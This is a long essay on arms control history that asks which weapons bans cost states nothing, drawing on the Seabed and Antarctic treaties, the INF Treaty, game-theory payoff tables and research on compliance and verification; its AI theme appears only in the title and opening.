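# Bans on Weapons That States Did Not Want, and What They Suggest About AI

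## What does it mean for a weapons ban to cost a state nothing?

Some of the best-kept arms control treaties ban weapons that the signatories had little wish to own. States have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the ocean floor, to keep Antarctica free of military bases, and to give up biological and chemical weapons. Most of them have kept most of these promises. People who want governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes point to such treaties as precedents, but how good a precedent each treaty makes depends on what its signatories gave up.

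The simplest example is a treaty, opened for signature in February 1971, that forbids its parties to place weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical weapons) on the ocean floor more than 12 miles from a coast. According to *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the parties reviewed the treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989 and judged it effective. Nobody had reported a breach by then. But US officials had already agreed in June 1968, before the negotiations began, that such a treaty would prohibit nothing in the Pentagon's current or projected plans, as Nitze (1968) told the US arms control agency in *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*. A state that keeps such a promise may be doing only what it would have done anyway.

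A renunciation is a state's declared decision, alone or by treaty, not to have or use a weapon. We find its cost by comparing what the state did with the counterfactual, which is what it would have done without the ban. If the two are the same, the renunciation was costless.

Much of the comparison depends on military utility, meaning what a weapon adds to a force beyond what its other weapons already do. A nuclear missile on the ocean floor could destroy a city, but its utility was in doubt because the same American officials agreed that most fixed seabed systems would cost more than missiles on land or on moving platforms at sea, such as submarines. The treaty did not restrict these substitutes, which are other weapons that do the same job. Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, matters more when a party could gain more by cheating.

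### Compliance and depth

In the early 1990s, some lawyers and political scientists took a hopeful view of treaties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) proposed assuming that states tend to keep the agreements they sign. It argued that breaches often result from vague wording, a government's lack of means, or changed circumstances rather than a calculation of advantage. It recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing. It considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Critics called this the "managerial" view because it treats a breach as a problem for the parties to manage together.

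The best-known reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was good and that enforcement had played little part in it, but denied that this showed enforcement to be unnecessary. In their example, a school board member wrongly concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. Her district has cut music teaching and its orchestras rehearse 75 percent less, yet she hears equally few wrong notes at fifteen of its concerts and at fifteen in a rival district that made no cuts. She overlooks that orchestras choose their programmes, and that one short of rehearsal time plays Haydn and avoids Mahler. States also choose their treaties, and seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect somebody to break.

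Chayes and Chayes give an example that supports the same point. The members of the International Whaling Convention complied fully with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

Downs and colleagues described how demanding a treaty is by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement requires little or no departure. Since nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, they suggested estimating it from the state of affairs at signature or from the trend in the years before. They admitted that both estimates are crude.

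Their argument that deep agreements need enforcement rests on a model of two countries setting tariffs. Without a treaty, each would charge 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but in any single period each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each country keeps to the deal because its partner would otherwise go back to high tariffs for a while. In their worked example, two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a 5 percent cut. The deepest cut a treaty can sustain is about 37 percent, and that requires a threat to retaliate forever. These figures depend on the functions they assumed and don't apply to missiles, but whenever countries can gain by cheating, deeper agreements need the threat of heavier punishment.

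Downs and colleagues then turned to the arms agreements that the United States had signed since 1945. Some, like the hot line between Washington and Moscow, limit no weapons. They judged that the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties changed little, because neither superpower had cost-effective plans for major weapons in those places or a mission that needed them. The two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s were also shallow. The first froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at about the existing level and let submarine-launched missiles increase. The second allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent.

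Negotiators in 1969 openly chose what was easy to agree on. Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, asked for authority to propose a seabed ban because it was "the only ENDC item that appears to be negotiable" (the ENDC was the disarmament committee in Geneva where the superpowers met). The agenda also included a halt to the production of nuclear material for weapons, which would have constrained the superpowers much more. A US paper from the time, published in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*, said the halt probably could not be negotiated because of Soviet objections.

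Some deep arms agreements do exist, which is a problem for the argument. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a whole class of missiles, and the first strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Neither had provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues partly conceded the point, but added that the comparison depends on how the Soviet Union, which no longer existed, would have behaved without the treaties. Later events somewhat support their case. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Debris from strikes in Ukraine has since confirmed that Russia uses the missile. Still, the accusation came more than 25 years after the signing, which is a long time for a deep treaty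 to last without formal enforcement.

Their other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships. They describe it as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than announced, which vague wording cannot explain.

The tariff model leaves out Chayes and Chayes's argument that negotiating a treaty is partly a way for governments to work out what their interests are. On this view, a state may want something different after the talks than it did before. If so, what the state would have done without the treaty is not a fixed baseline. Downs and colleagues partly agreed. They thought that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. They also conceded that their own argument "fizzles" if situations in which states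 gain by cheating are rarer than game theorists suppose, and that there is no easy way to observe what states really prefer.

### Three weapons and two states

So the need for enforcement depends on how each state would respond to its rival's choice. In an invented example, states A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon. Building it costs 2, and a rival's weapon does 6 of harm. A state that has the weapon alone gains *a*, and a state that matches a rival's weapon averts *m* of the harm. A's payoff is 0 if neither builds, *a* − 2 if only A builds, −6 if only B builds, and *m* − 8 if both do (the harm of 6 and the cost of 2, less what matching averts). B's payoffs mirror A's.

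| A's payoff when | Unwanted weapon (*a* = 1, *m* = 1) | Assurance problem (*a* = 1, *m* = 4) | Coveted weapon (*a* = 4, *m* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Only B builds | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Both build | −7 | −4 | −4 |

If B has not built the weapon, A has reason to build it only if *a* is more than the cost of 2. If B has built it, A has reason to do the same only if *m* is more than 2.

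When neither state wants a weapon, building it leaves A worse off by 1 whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so neither builds it. A treaty banning the weapon changes no one's behaviour, so its depth is zero, and both states will comply without inspectors or penalties. Downs and colleagues saw the seabed treaty this way. They thought such a treaty still had some value because it gives each side some tangible reassurance about the other's intentions, but that reassurance is a separate benefit, and the compliance record is no evidence of it.

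In the assurance problem, each state would rather go without the weapon, but only if its rival does too. If B goes without, A's payoff is 0 for going without and −1 for building. If B builds, A's payoff is −6 for going without and −4 for building. Both going without is stable, and so is both building, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will build with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is −6*p* from going without and −1 − 3*p* from building, so A holds back as long as *p* is below one third. A treaty can help a great deal by lowering *p*, and verification can help more. The treaty needs no punishment beyond each state's knowledge that its rival would build in response. But it is hard to tell what the treaty achieved, because compliance would look the same whether or not the states would have raced without it. If they would have raced, the treaty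 left each of them better off by 4, and if they would have trusted each other anyway, it gained them nothing.

The coveted weapon is harder to ban. A gains 2 by building if B refrains, and loses less by building than by refraining if B builds. B faces the same choice, so both build and each ends up at −4, although both would prefer the 0 from neither building. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty is worth 4 to each side, but each can gain 2 by breaking it while the other keeps it. Good information about the rival does not solve this, because A would build even if it were certain that B would not.

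Something must therefore make A lose more by cheating than it gains. If the states face the same choice every year, B's threat to build in response can do this, because A loses 4 in each year that both build. Let *a* be 10, so that A gains 8 by cheating. If each year's payoff counts for 95 percent of the previous year's, as in the tariff model, A loses about 7.4 over two years of retaliation, which is too little to deter it, and about 10.8 over three years, which is enough.

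The two schools seem less opposed in light of this example. An assurance problem calls for the openness and consultation that Chayes and Chayes recommend, while a ban on a weapon that states want calls for punishing violations. The schools disagree largely about which situation is more common. The answer depends on the particular weapons, and a record of compliance cannot provide it.

### When the cost falls, and on whom

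The example treats *a* and *m* as fixed, but for real weapons they can change, so a ban that costs nothing at signature can cost a lot later. Pentagon officials saw this in 1968. They agreed that the seabed proposal affected no existing plan, but would not agree that the banned weapons might never be useful. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, opposed the treaty for this reason in April 1969. Ware (1969) passed their paper to the defence secretary in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. The paper focused on the risk to "possible future US strategic nuclear programs" rather than on current programmes.

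The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, shows how a ban can begin to constrain a state years after it signs. According to Downs and colleagues, neither superpower had the technology or the budget for a major system in 1972. As interceptors improved, the treaty came to forbid something the United States might well have built. It had become a deeper commitment, although its text had not changed. By 1996, Downs and colleagues thought the treaty was already under the strain that their theory predicts.

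Something similar may now be happening on the seabed. In May 2026 the German broadcasters WDR and NDR, citing Western intelligence sources, reported a secret Russian project to hide nuclear missiles at depths of several hundred metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s secret “Skythen” project would station nuclear missiles on seabed* (2026). Ukrinform's *Russia reportedly developing secret project to deploy nuclear missiles on seabed* says only that Russia may be pursuing such a project. Missiles within 12 miles of Russia's own coast would not break the treaty. But if the reports are right, one of the treaty's original sponsors has found a use for a weapon it once gave up without sacrifice.

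A weapons ban can also be a loss for one part of a government and not for the rest. In April 1969, *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* informed the White House that the Joint Chiefs would oppose a seabed treaty, that the State Department and the arms control agency would support it, and that the Chiefs' own staff expected the Chiefs to lose. Besides wanting to keep options open, the Chiefs thought a ban would take more from the United States, because the Soviet Union had more room to deploy missiles on land and poorer access to the deep ocean. The State Department gave up nothing it cared about. Saying that the treaty cost the United States nothing therefore adopts the view of the side that won the argument.

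A ban on a weapon that a state does not want may also make it harder to argue for that weapon later. Chayes and Chayes write that once a treaty is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine, and anyone who proposes to violate it outright "bears a heavy burden of persuasion". An admiral who wanted missiles on the seabed would have needed a budget in 1968, and by 1980 he would also have needed a case for breaking a treaty.

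## How can one tell whether giving up a weapon cost a state anything?

The evidence for what a state lost by accepting a ban is always indirect, but some kinds are much better than others. The best is what officials wrote to each other before the decision, when they needed to know what the weapon was worth and had no loss to explain away. In 1968, for example, US officials agreed among themselves that a seabed treaty would not affect the Pentagon's plans. Officials were still arguing a case in these papers, and had a motive to call the weapon useless if they wanted a treaty or to think up uses for it if they didn't. A paper is most convincing where its author concedes a point that weakens their own case, as the Joint Chiefs did when they based their opposition to the seabed treaty on future programmes rather than current ones.

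Budgets and force plans are the next evidence to check. A state that has paid for factories, trained crews and set deployment dates evidently wanted the weapon. A lack of spending is weaker evidence that a state didn't want it, because a government that expects a ban may stop spending before it signs.

The armed services know more about a weapon than anyone else, but they also compete with one another for money, so a service's opinion of a weapon may reflect its own budget interests. In January 2021 the US Army was investing in long-range ground-launched missiles, which the INF Treaty had banned until 2019. A senior Air Force general, Timothy Ray, called the investment a "stupid idea". *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024), a Russian account, explains that the Air Force had been trying since the 1950s to keep the Army out of this field.

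Anyone can list a weapon's substitutes from public sources, and a good substitute limits how much a state can lose from a ban. But few substitutes are perfect. In March 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress that the United States could meet all its military requirements while complying with the INF Treaty. He added that ground-based missiles would make its forces more flexible and increase the scale of what they could strike.

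Counting the weapons a state destroyed is easy, but it is an unreliable measure of what the state gave up. A state may destroy old stock that it was going to scrap anyway, and one that was about to start building may give up a great deal without destroying anything. Hedges, meaning the research, facilities or legal exceptions that a state keeps in case it needs to revive or counter the weapon, are also ambiguous. Keeping a laboratory open suggests that the government thinks the weapon could matter one day, but it also means that the government has given up less than the treaty's text implies.

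A lack of inspections is even harder to interpret. A state may do without inspectors because it expects nobody to cheat, because it can watch its rival from outside, or because it doesn't want foreign inspectors at home.

How a state behaves after its circumstances change is the weakest evidence of how much it lost by giving up the weapon, since by then it may have a new government and new enemies. This behavior is the best evidence of whether the ban has since become a disadvantage, and outsiders can often observe it when the archives are closed.

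### Ways to misread the evidence

Officials tend to play down a weapon's value once they have given it up. When the Supreme Soviet considered the INF Treaty in 1988, the chief of the Soviet general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, told the legislators it would free tens of thousands of soldiers for other work. Another general said it would save more than $80 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*. In memoirs published four years later, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Akhromeyev condemned the decision to include one of the army's newest missiles in the treaty, as Chekov notes. A staff paper from 1986 would be better evidence than either statement, because a serving officer can hardly attack a treaty his government has just signed, and a retired one may want to blame the politicians.

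Even when staff papers exist, historians can usually read only one side's. The American documents on the seabed treaty have been published, but much of the Soviet record remains closed. It is therefore easier to show that Washington lost nothing by a ban than that Moscow lost nothing, and the two governments may have valued the weapon differently.

States also tend to join treaties whose terms they already meet. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied this problem using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and similar transactions. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had signed had restrictions in about 26 percent of the yearly observations, compared with about 76 percent for those that had not. But among countries that eventually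 signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they did so. The IMF discouraged countries from signing until they had removed most restrictions.

Von Stein compares this to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. The two groups differ from the start, so doctors cannot tell what the drug did by comparing their health afterwards. Beth Simmons had earlier controlled for measurable differences and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein also tried to correct for differences that nobody can measure, such as a government's commitment to open markets. Her estimate was about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal promise itself had little effect.

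Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both. A government that expects to be penalized for breaking its word will sign only if it thinks it can comply, and will then try harder than others to do so. Some countries may also have lifted their restrictions because they were planning to sign, so part of the improvement before signature may be an effect of the treaty. They also showed that most of the drop from 27 to 13 came from other changes von Stein had made to the statistical model. Within her own model, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from about 16 points to 13. Their preferred method, which compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, gave a figure close to the original one. Lupu (2013), in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment*, still found serious limitations in all the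 corrections scholars had used.

Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but von Stein's warning still applies to weapons bans, where statistical methods help much less. Those methods need many countries that sign at different times, and a ban that mattered mainly to two superpowers doesn't provide them. One needs dated documents to tell whether a state had dropped a weapon before anyone proposed the treaty or because a treaty was coming.

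A moral taboo can create the same confusion over a longer period. If soldiers and voters find a weapon shameful, the army won't train with it and engineers won't improve it. Staff officers can then truthfully report that it adds little. Their reports will resemble those on a weapon that never worked well, even though the taboo has deprived the state of a weapon that might have been useful. The best check is what the armed services thought of the weapon before the taboo took hold, or in countries that did not share it.

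### What inspectors would see

A theory of why states refuse inspectors helps resolve the ambiguity about verification. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin by asking why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, when in principle they could negotiate the same balance of power and save money. Fear of secret cheating does not explain this, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in.

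Their explanation is that inspectors see more than the banned weapon. Monitoring has to reveal enough for the other side to catch cheating, but not so much that the other side may do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own forces. If inspectors would expose many other secrets, no level of inspection meets both requirements, and the states go on arming. The model predicts a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, when inspectors would see only the banned weapon.

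In the model, state B can try to acquire a weapon while state A watches. Each attempt costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Success improves B's expected payoff from a conflict by *g*, and B multiplies next period's payoffs by a discount factor *δ*, which is a little below 1. Without a deal, B makes the attempt if *k* < *δλg*. Suppose, hypothetically, that *k* is 1, *λ* is 0.2 and *δ* is 0.95. If *g* is 10, an attempt is worth 1.9, so B makes it. If *g* is only 4, an attempt is worth 0.76, which is less than it costs, so B does not.

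Coe and Vaynman assume that B wants to arm and discard the other possibility as "uninteresting", because a state that would not arm anyway needs no deal. Yet that is the case of the unwanted weapon, and their formula covers it. A deal without inspectors holds if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλg* − *k*

Here *τ* is the chance that A's intelligence services notice an attempt that has failed so far, *S* is what the deal saves the two sides together, and *g* is B's gain over what it would get if A caught it. The left side is what B risks by cheating, and the right side is its temptation to cheat. For the unwanted weapon in the example, the right side is 0.76 − 1 = −0.24. The deal saves no money, so *S* is zero, because neither side would have spent anything on arming. The condition still holds, and the deal is safe, even if *τ* is zero and A has no chance of noticing an attempt.

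All three cases that Coe and Vaynman examine concern weapons that a state wanted, or that a rival thought it wanted. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq stopped its work on weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the agency that guarded him and had hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. American officials generally took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Tapes of his meetings that surfaced later show him and his advisers discussing the danger that inspectors posed to the regime. So a refusal to admit inspectors is poor evidence that a state values the weapon they are looking for.

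Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. The ships took years to build in open yards, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Aircraft and armies were harder to limit because civilian factories and conscripts could switch quickly to military use. Limits on these would have required inspectors, which Britain refused to accept. Its stocks of war material were so low that ministers spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and inspections might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

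The third case is the Cold War. A 1964 proposal to freeze the superpowers' missile forces failed because it depended on inspectors whom neither side really wanted. The first SALT agreement succeeded eight years later because satellites could by then count missile silos. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the missiles themselves. The evidence for this case is mostly American, and relations between the superpowers had also improved by 1972, so satellites may not fully explain the agreement's success.

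Even when states admit inspectors to check a ban on an unwanted weapon, the inspectors may see very little, since a state has no secret factories or bases for a weapon it has never built. Coe and Vaynman point out that the Soviet Union rejected inspectors for decades but accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which they would visit no Soviet territory. But the absence of inspectors does not prove that a weapon was unwanted, since the naval treaties had none and limited ships that every signatory wanted.

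Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a later book that draws on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, suggests why states might sign an agreement to give up a weapon they would forgo anyway. States that expect each other to hold back can leave the matter informal. When political upheaval in one country makes the others less sure that it will hold back, they write the arrangement down and add light reporting requirements. Between rivals who expect cheating, the same uncertainty can make a deal worth the risk for the first time, but only with heavy monitoring. On this theory, the amount of inspection that states insist on is a rough measure of how much each thinks the other wants the weapon.

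### A ban that cost something

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. At the signing in December 1987, Ronald Reagan said that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo" (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*). The evidence supports him, most clearly for the Soviet Union.

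Moscow had built and deployed the missiles at great expense and had uses for them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach targets throughout Europe, and the Soviet Union aimed 162 of them at China, according to Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. Mikhail Gorbachev gave them up partly to get rid of the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which he described at a planning meeting in October 1986 as "a gun to our temple". Soviet officers thought the Pershing II could fly 2,500 kilometres. Chekov puts its real range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from its bases. Gorbachev may therefore have given up more than he needed to, but he plainly thought he was exchanging one valuable thing for another.

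The sharpest complaints came from the Soviet military and concerned the Oka, a new short-range missile that NATO called the SS-23. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, list it as the main example of the advanced weapons that Soviet leaders sacrificed. Russian experts often say that its range was below 500 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, but the Americans said that it was above. Some of the Russian experts believe that the United States cancelled a new short-range missile in return. Chekov doubts this because the cancellation came in 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen and the missile was no longer needed.

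It is less clear how much the United States gave up. It had also built and deployed its missiles, and without a treaty it would probably have kept them in Europe. But when NATO decided in 1979 to install them, it offered at the same time to negotiate them away. A government loses less by surrendering a weapon that it bought partly as a bargaining chip.

The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, and the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) gives the totals by type.

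| Soviet missiles | Destroyed | American missiles | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 654 | Pershing II | 234 |
| SS-12 | 718 | Pershing IA | 169 |
| SS-23 (Oka) | 239 | Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 |
| SS-4 and SS-5 | 155 | | |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile | 80 | | |
| Total | 1,846 | Total | 846 |

These totals exaggerate the difference in what the two sides lost. The Soviet Union kept large reserves for wartime, and it had never deployed the 80 cruise missiles. Chekov counts 667 deployed Soviet missiles against 442 American ones, while Richter, using the treaty's data, gives 857 and 429. On either count, more than half of what the Soviet Union destroyed was in storage. Both sides also removed the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missiles, and the treaty did not require them to dismantle the warheads.

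The treaty did not cover missiles on aircraft and ships, and these substitutes reduced the loss, especially for the United States. In January 1991 the United States had about 1,700 nuclear cruise missiles for its bombers and 350 at sea, while the Soviet Union had about 800 for its bombers and 146 at sea. A country that relied on its navy and air force could replace much of what it had given up, while a land power could replace less.

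Problems with verification nearly prevented the treaty, as one would expect for a weapon that both sides wanted. Satellites could not track missiles that trucks moved at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, a plan officials nicknamed "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the cereal. When the Soviet Union seemed likely to accept, the United States had second thoughts about allowing inspectors on its own soil, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection, according to Coe and Vaynman. In August 1986, when the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces, Akhromeyev warned that the Americans would see how disorganised Soviet divisions were. The political leaders outvoted him because they had concluded that secrecy protected the army more from embarrassment than from attack.

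The final treaty allowed inspectors into a fixed list of sites. They needed to give only 16 hours' notice of their arrival and could wait until they were in the country to name the site. Each side could make 20 visits a year at first, and 10 a year by the end of the thirteen-year inspection period. The hardest problem was the plant at Votkinsk in Russia, which made a permitted missile, the SS-25, that looked much like the banned SS-20. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and showed little else. By the mid-1990s American inspectors had made about 450 visits, and the Soviet Union and its successors about 270. Teams of up to 30 inspectors also lived outside Votkinsk and a plant in Utah.

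The treaty's later history confirms that it had come to constrain both countries. Washington accused Moscow of testing a banned missile, but the United States also had its own reason to leave. China had not signed, and in the 2010s it deployed many missiles of the banned ranges, including the DF-26, which can fly about 4,000 kilometres. Two American admirals who commanded forces in the Pacific complained to Congress in 2017 and 2018 that the treaty held the United States back there. Chekov thinks China was the main reason for the American withdrawal in August 2019 and the Russian missile was the official one. President Trump gave both reasons in public. By 2024 the United States was developing at least three missiles that the treaty would have banned.

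## What did states give up in Antarctica and on the seabed?

When twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959, they disagreed over who owned the continent, but none of them had weapons there to destroy. The INF Treaty, by contrast, made two countries destroy missiles they had paid for.

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica: Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile. Three of the claims overlapped on the peninsula that points towards South America, and in 1952 an Argentine party there fired a machine gun over the heads of a British one. The United States had made no claim and recognised none, but it reserved the right to claim land that Americans had explored. The Soviet Union also reserved its rights, citing a Russian voyage around the continent in 1819–21.

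Soviet expeditions then arrived for the International Geophysical Year, a joint programme of research on the earth and its atmosphere that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. By February 1958 the Soviet Union had five bases, all in the sector that Australia claimed, and only the American effort was larger. US intelligence agencies expected the Soviets to stay after the programme ended, according to the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958). Australia was already worried in September 1955, when its ambassador told American officials that his country could not let land within aircraft range fall into hostile hands, according to declassified papers cited in Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration’s Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* (2014).

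### What the military thought Antarctica was worth

In July 1954 President Eisenhower approved a US policy that described Antarctica as having "only remote strategic significance", though it acknowledged that new technology might change this. The officials who drafted the policy had recommended an early American claim, so they had some reason to overstate the continent's importance. Eighteen months later the Joint Chiefs argued against a wide claim because it could start disputes over areas of little or no value to the United States.

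Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, circulated a new draft policy that again called Antarctica's strategic significance remote, with a partial exception for the peninsula and the strait between it and South America, which it ranked as the most important areas in purely strategic terms. The government was reluctant to spend money even on science there. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that when the Council discussed the draft in June 1957, Eisenhower doubted that the United States would need permanent stations after the research year, and the defence secretary complained about the cost.

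The most useful evidence is in the minutes of the National Security Council (1958) for 6 March, when the council decided to seek a treaty that included the Soviet Union. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had first wanted to keep the Soviets out, but he now thought that only force could remove them and that the United States should settle for keeping everyone's bases off the continent. He worried about the next twenty years or more, and recalled that nobody had seen much advantage in Alaska when the United States bought it. But he conceded that military use was unlikely in the near future, which weakened his case for a treaty.

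Admiral Arleigh Burke, who spoke for the Joint Chiefs, also doubted that bases in the Antarctic were feasible. His opinion is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had a motive to play down the danger of a Soviet base. The Chiefs opposed any arrangement that gave Moscow a voice, and Eisenhower had just cited that danger as a reason for such an arrangement.

Antarctica had one real use for the armed forces, which was training in extreme cold. In the summer of 1946–47 the US Navy sent 13 ships and about 4,700 men there on Operation Highjump, partly for that purpose. The Antarctic Treaty banned such exercises, but the Navy could train in Alaska or Greenland instead.

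### The terms of 1959

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans military measures such as bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It still lets states use military personnel and equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted something like this. At a meeting in January 1958, Burke objected to the word "demilitarization" because anyone could convert an airfield to military use. General Eddleman of the Army suggested banning only purely military activity, and the State Department agreed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). The Pentagon already ran the logistics for American scientists in Antarctica, and this wording allowed it to continue.

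Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty froze the territorial dispute. A state that signs does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

This article removed a reason to compete. In March 1955 an American staff study had concluded that any legal settlement would probably take account of how early, how intensively and how continuously each country had been active in the region, so a country had to keep building stations because its rivals did. After 1959 a new station no longer gave its owner any legal advantage.

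Article V of the Antarctic Treaty bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. The ban covers civilian explosions, which American engineers then hoped to use to dig harbours. India had worried that the continent might become a nuclear test site, according to a State Department study. The superpowers had test ranges elsewhere, so they lost little by agreeing. The article does not ban reactors, and the US Navy ran a small one at its McMurdo station from 1962 to 1972.

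Article VII gives observers complete freedom of access, at any time, to every part of Antarctica. They may inspect all stations, installations and equipment, and any ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. They may also observe from the air. Each state must announce its expeditions, its stations and any military personnel it sends. Only the consultative parties may appoint observers. These are the original signatories and later members that do substantial research on the continent.

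No other agreement between the superpowers in that period allowed as much inspection as the Antarctic Treaty. Negotiators in Geneva were then starting to discuss a ban on nuclear tests, and they spent years arguing over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow on its territory. The treaty they reached in 1963 did not ban underground tests, the kind that seemed to need inspectors. Eisenhower had expected "a very tough inspection problem" in Antarctica too.

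Inspection proved easy to agree on because inspectors would not visit either superpower's own territory and would see little except what they had come to check. A station contained huts, fuel and instruments, and its scientists were already exchanging data with foreigners. The Americans also wanted inspection, and Paul Daniels, the State Department's negotiator, told the Joint Chiefs that an international arrangement would give them a better chance to see what the Soviets were doing. Article IV made inspection easier for the seven claimants to accept, because under it a foreign observer's visit could not count against their claims to sovereignty.

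### Inspections since 1963

New Zealand sent the first observers to American stations in 1963, and American observers visited Soviet stations early the next year. Several governments have inspected stations since then, and none has reported finding a military base or a weapons test. They have mostly complained about waste, fuel storage and poorly maintained buildings.

The compliance record is good, but it rests on limited inspections. Ships and aircraft are expensive, so a few wealthy countries make most of the visits, usually in summer and often around the Antarctic Peninsula, where many stations are close together. Nobody has tested the system against a state trying hard to hide something.

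The present dispute is over equipment with both civilian and military uses. An antenna that collects weather data can also receive intelligence from military satellites, and a ground station that improves the accuracy of a navigation system helps missiles as well as ships. China opened its Qinling station on the Ross Sea in 2024. American analysts had warned that a satellite station there could pick up signals from Australia and New Zealand, while China described its work as scientific. The Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal made a similar charge in 2011 about Norway's satellite station at Troll. Under Article VII, an inspector can examine the antenna but cannot easily learn who uses the data in Beijing or Oslo. Article I does not settle the matter either, because it does not define "peaceful purposes" beyond its examples.

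The Antarctic Treaty has no expiry date, though the press often reports that it expires in 2048. Any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty since 1991, but none has done so. The 2048 date comes from the Madrid Protocol, a 1991 environmental agreement that bans mining. In that year, fifty years after the protocol took effect, consultative parties may begin asking for a conference to review it. Lifting the mining ban would still require the agreement of three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991, and binding rules on mining would have to be in place.

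### The cost in Antarctica

The evidence that the United States gave up little by keeping weapons out of Antarctica is about as strong as such evidence gets. In papers that cover four years and predate the decision, officials who disagreed about policy agreed that the continent had little military value. Budgets and force plans fit this, since nobody was paying for a base. The Soviet side is less certain. The CIA knew of no Soviet military interest beyond the value of the scientific data, and it thought missile tests or bases for submarines and aircraft possible but unlikely. The Soviet papers that could confirm this outside estimate are mostly closed.

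The signatories of the Antarctic Treaty mainly gave up territorial ambitions, which a study of weapons alone would miss. In April 1957 both the State Department and the Pentagon thought the time was right for an American claim, but Article IV ended that option. Argentina and Chile, whose governments treated their claims as a matter of national honour, had to let foreigners inspect land that they regarded as their own.

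### Two drafts for the ocean floor

The seabed talks also began with fears of a scramble for an unowned region. In August 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. The military questions went to the disarmament committee in Geneva, where the superpowers presented rival draft treaties in 1969.

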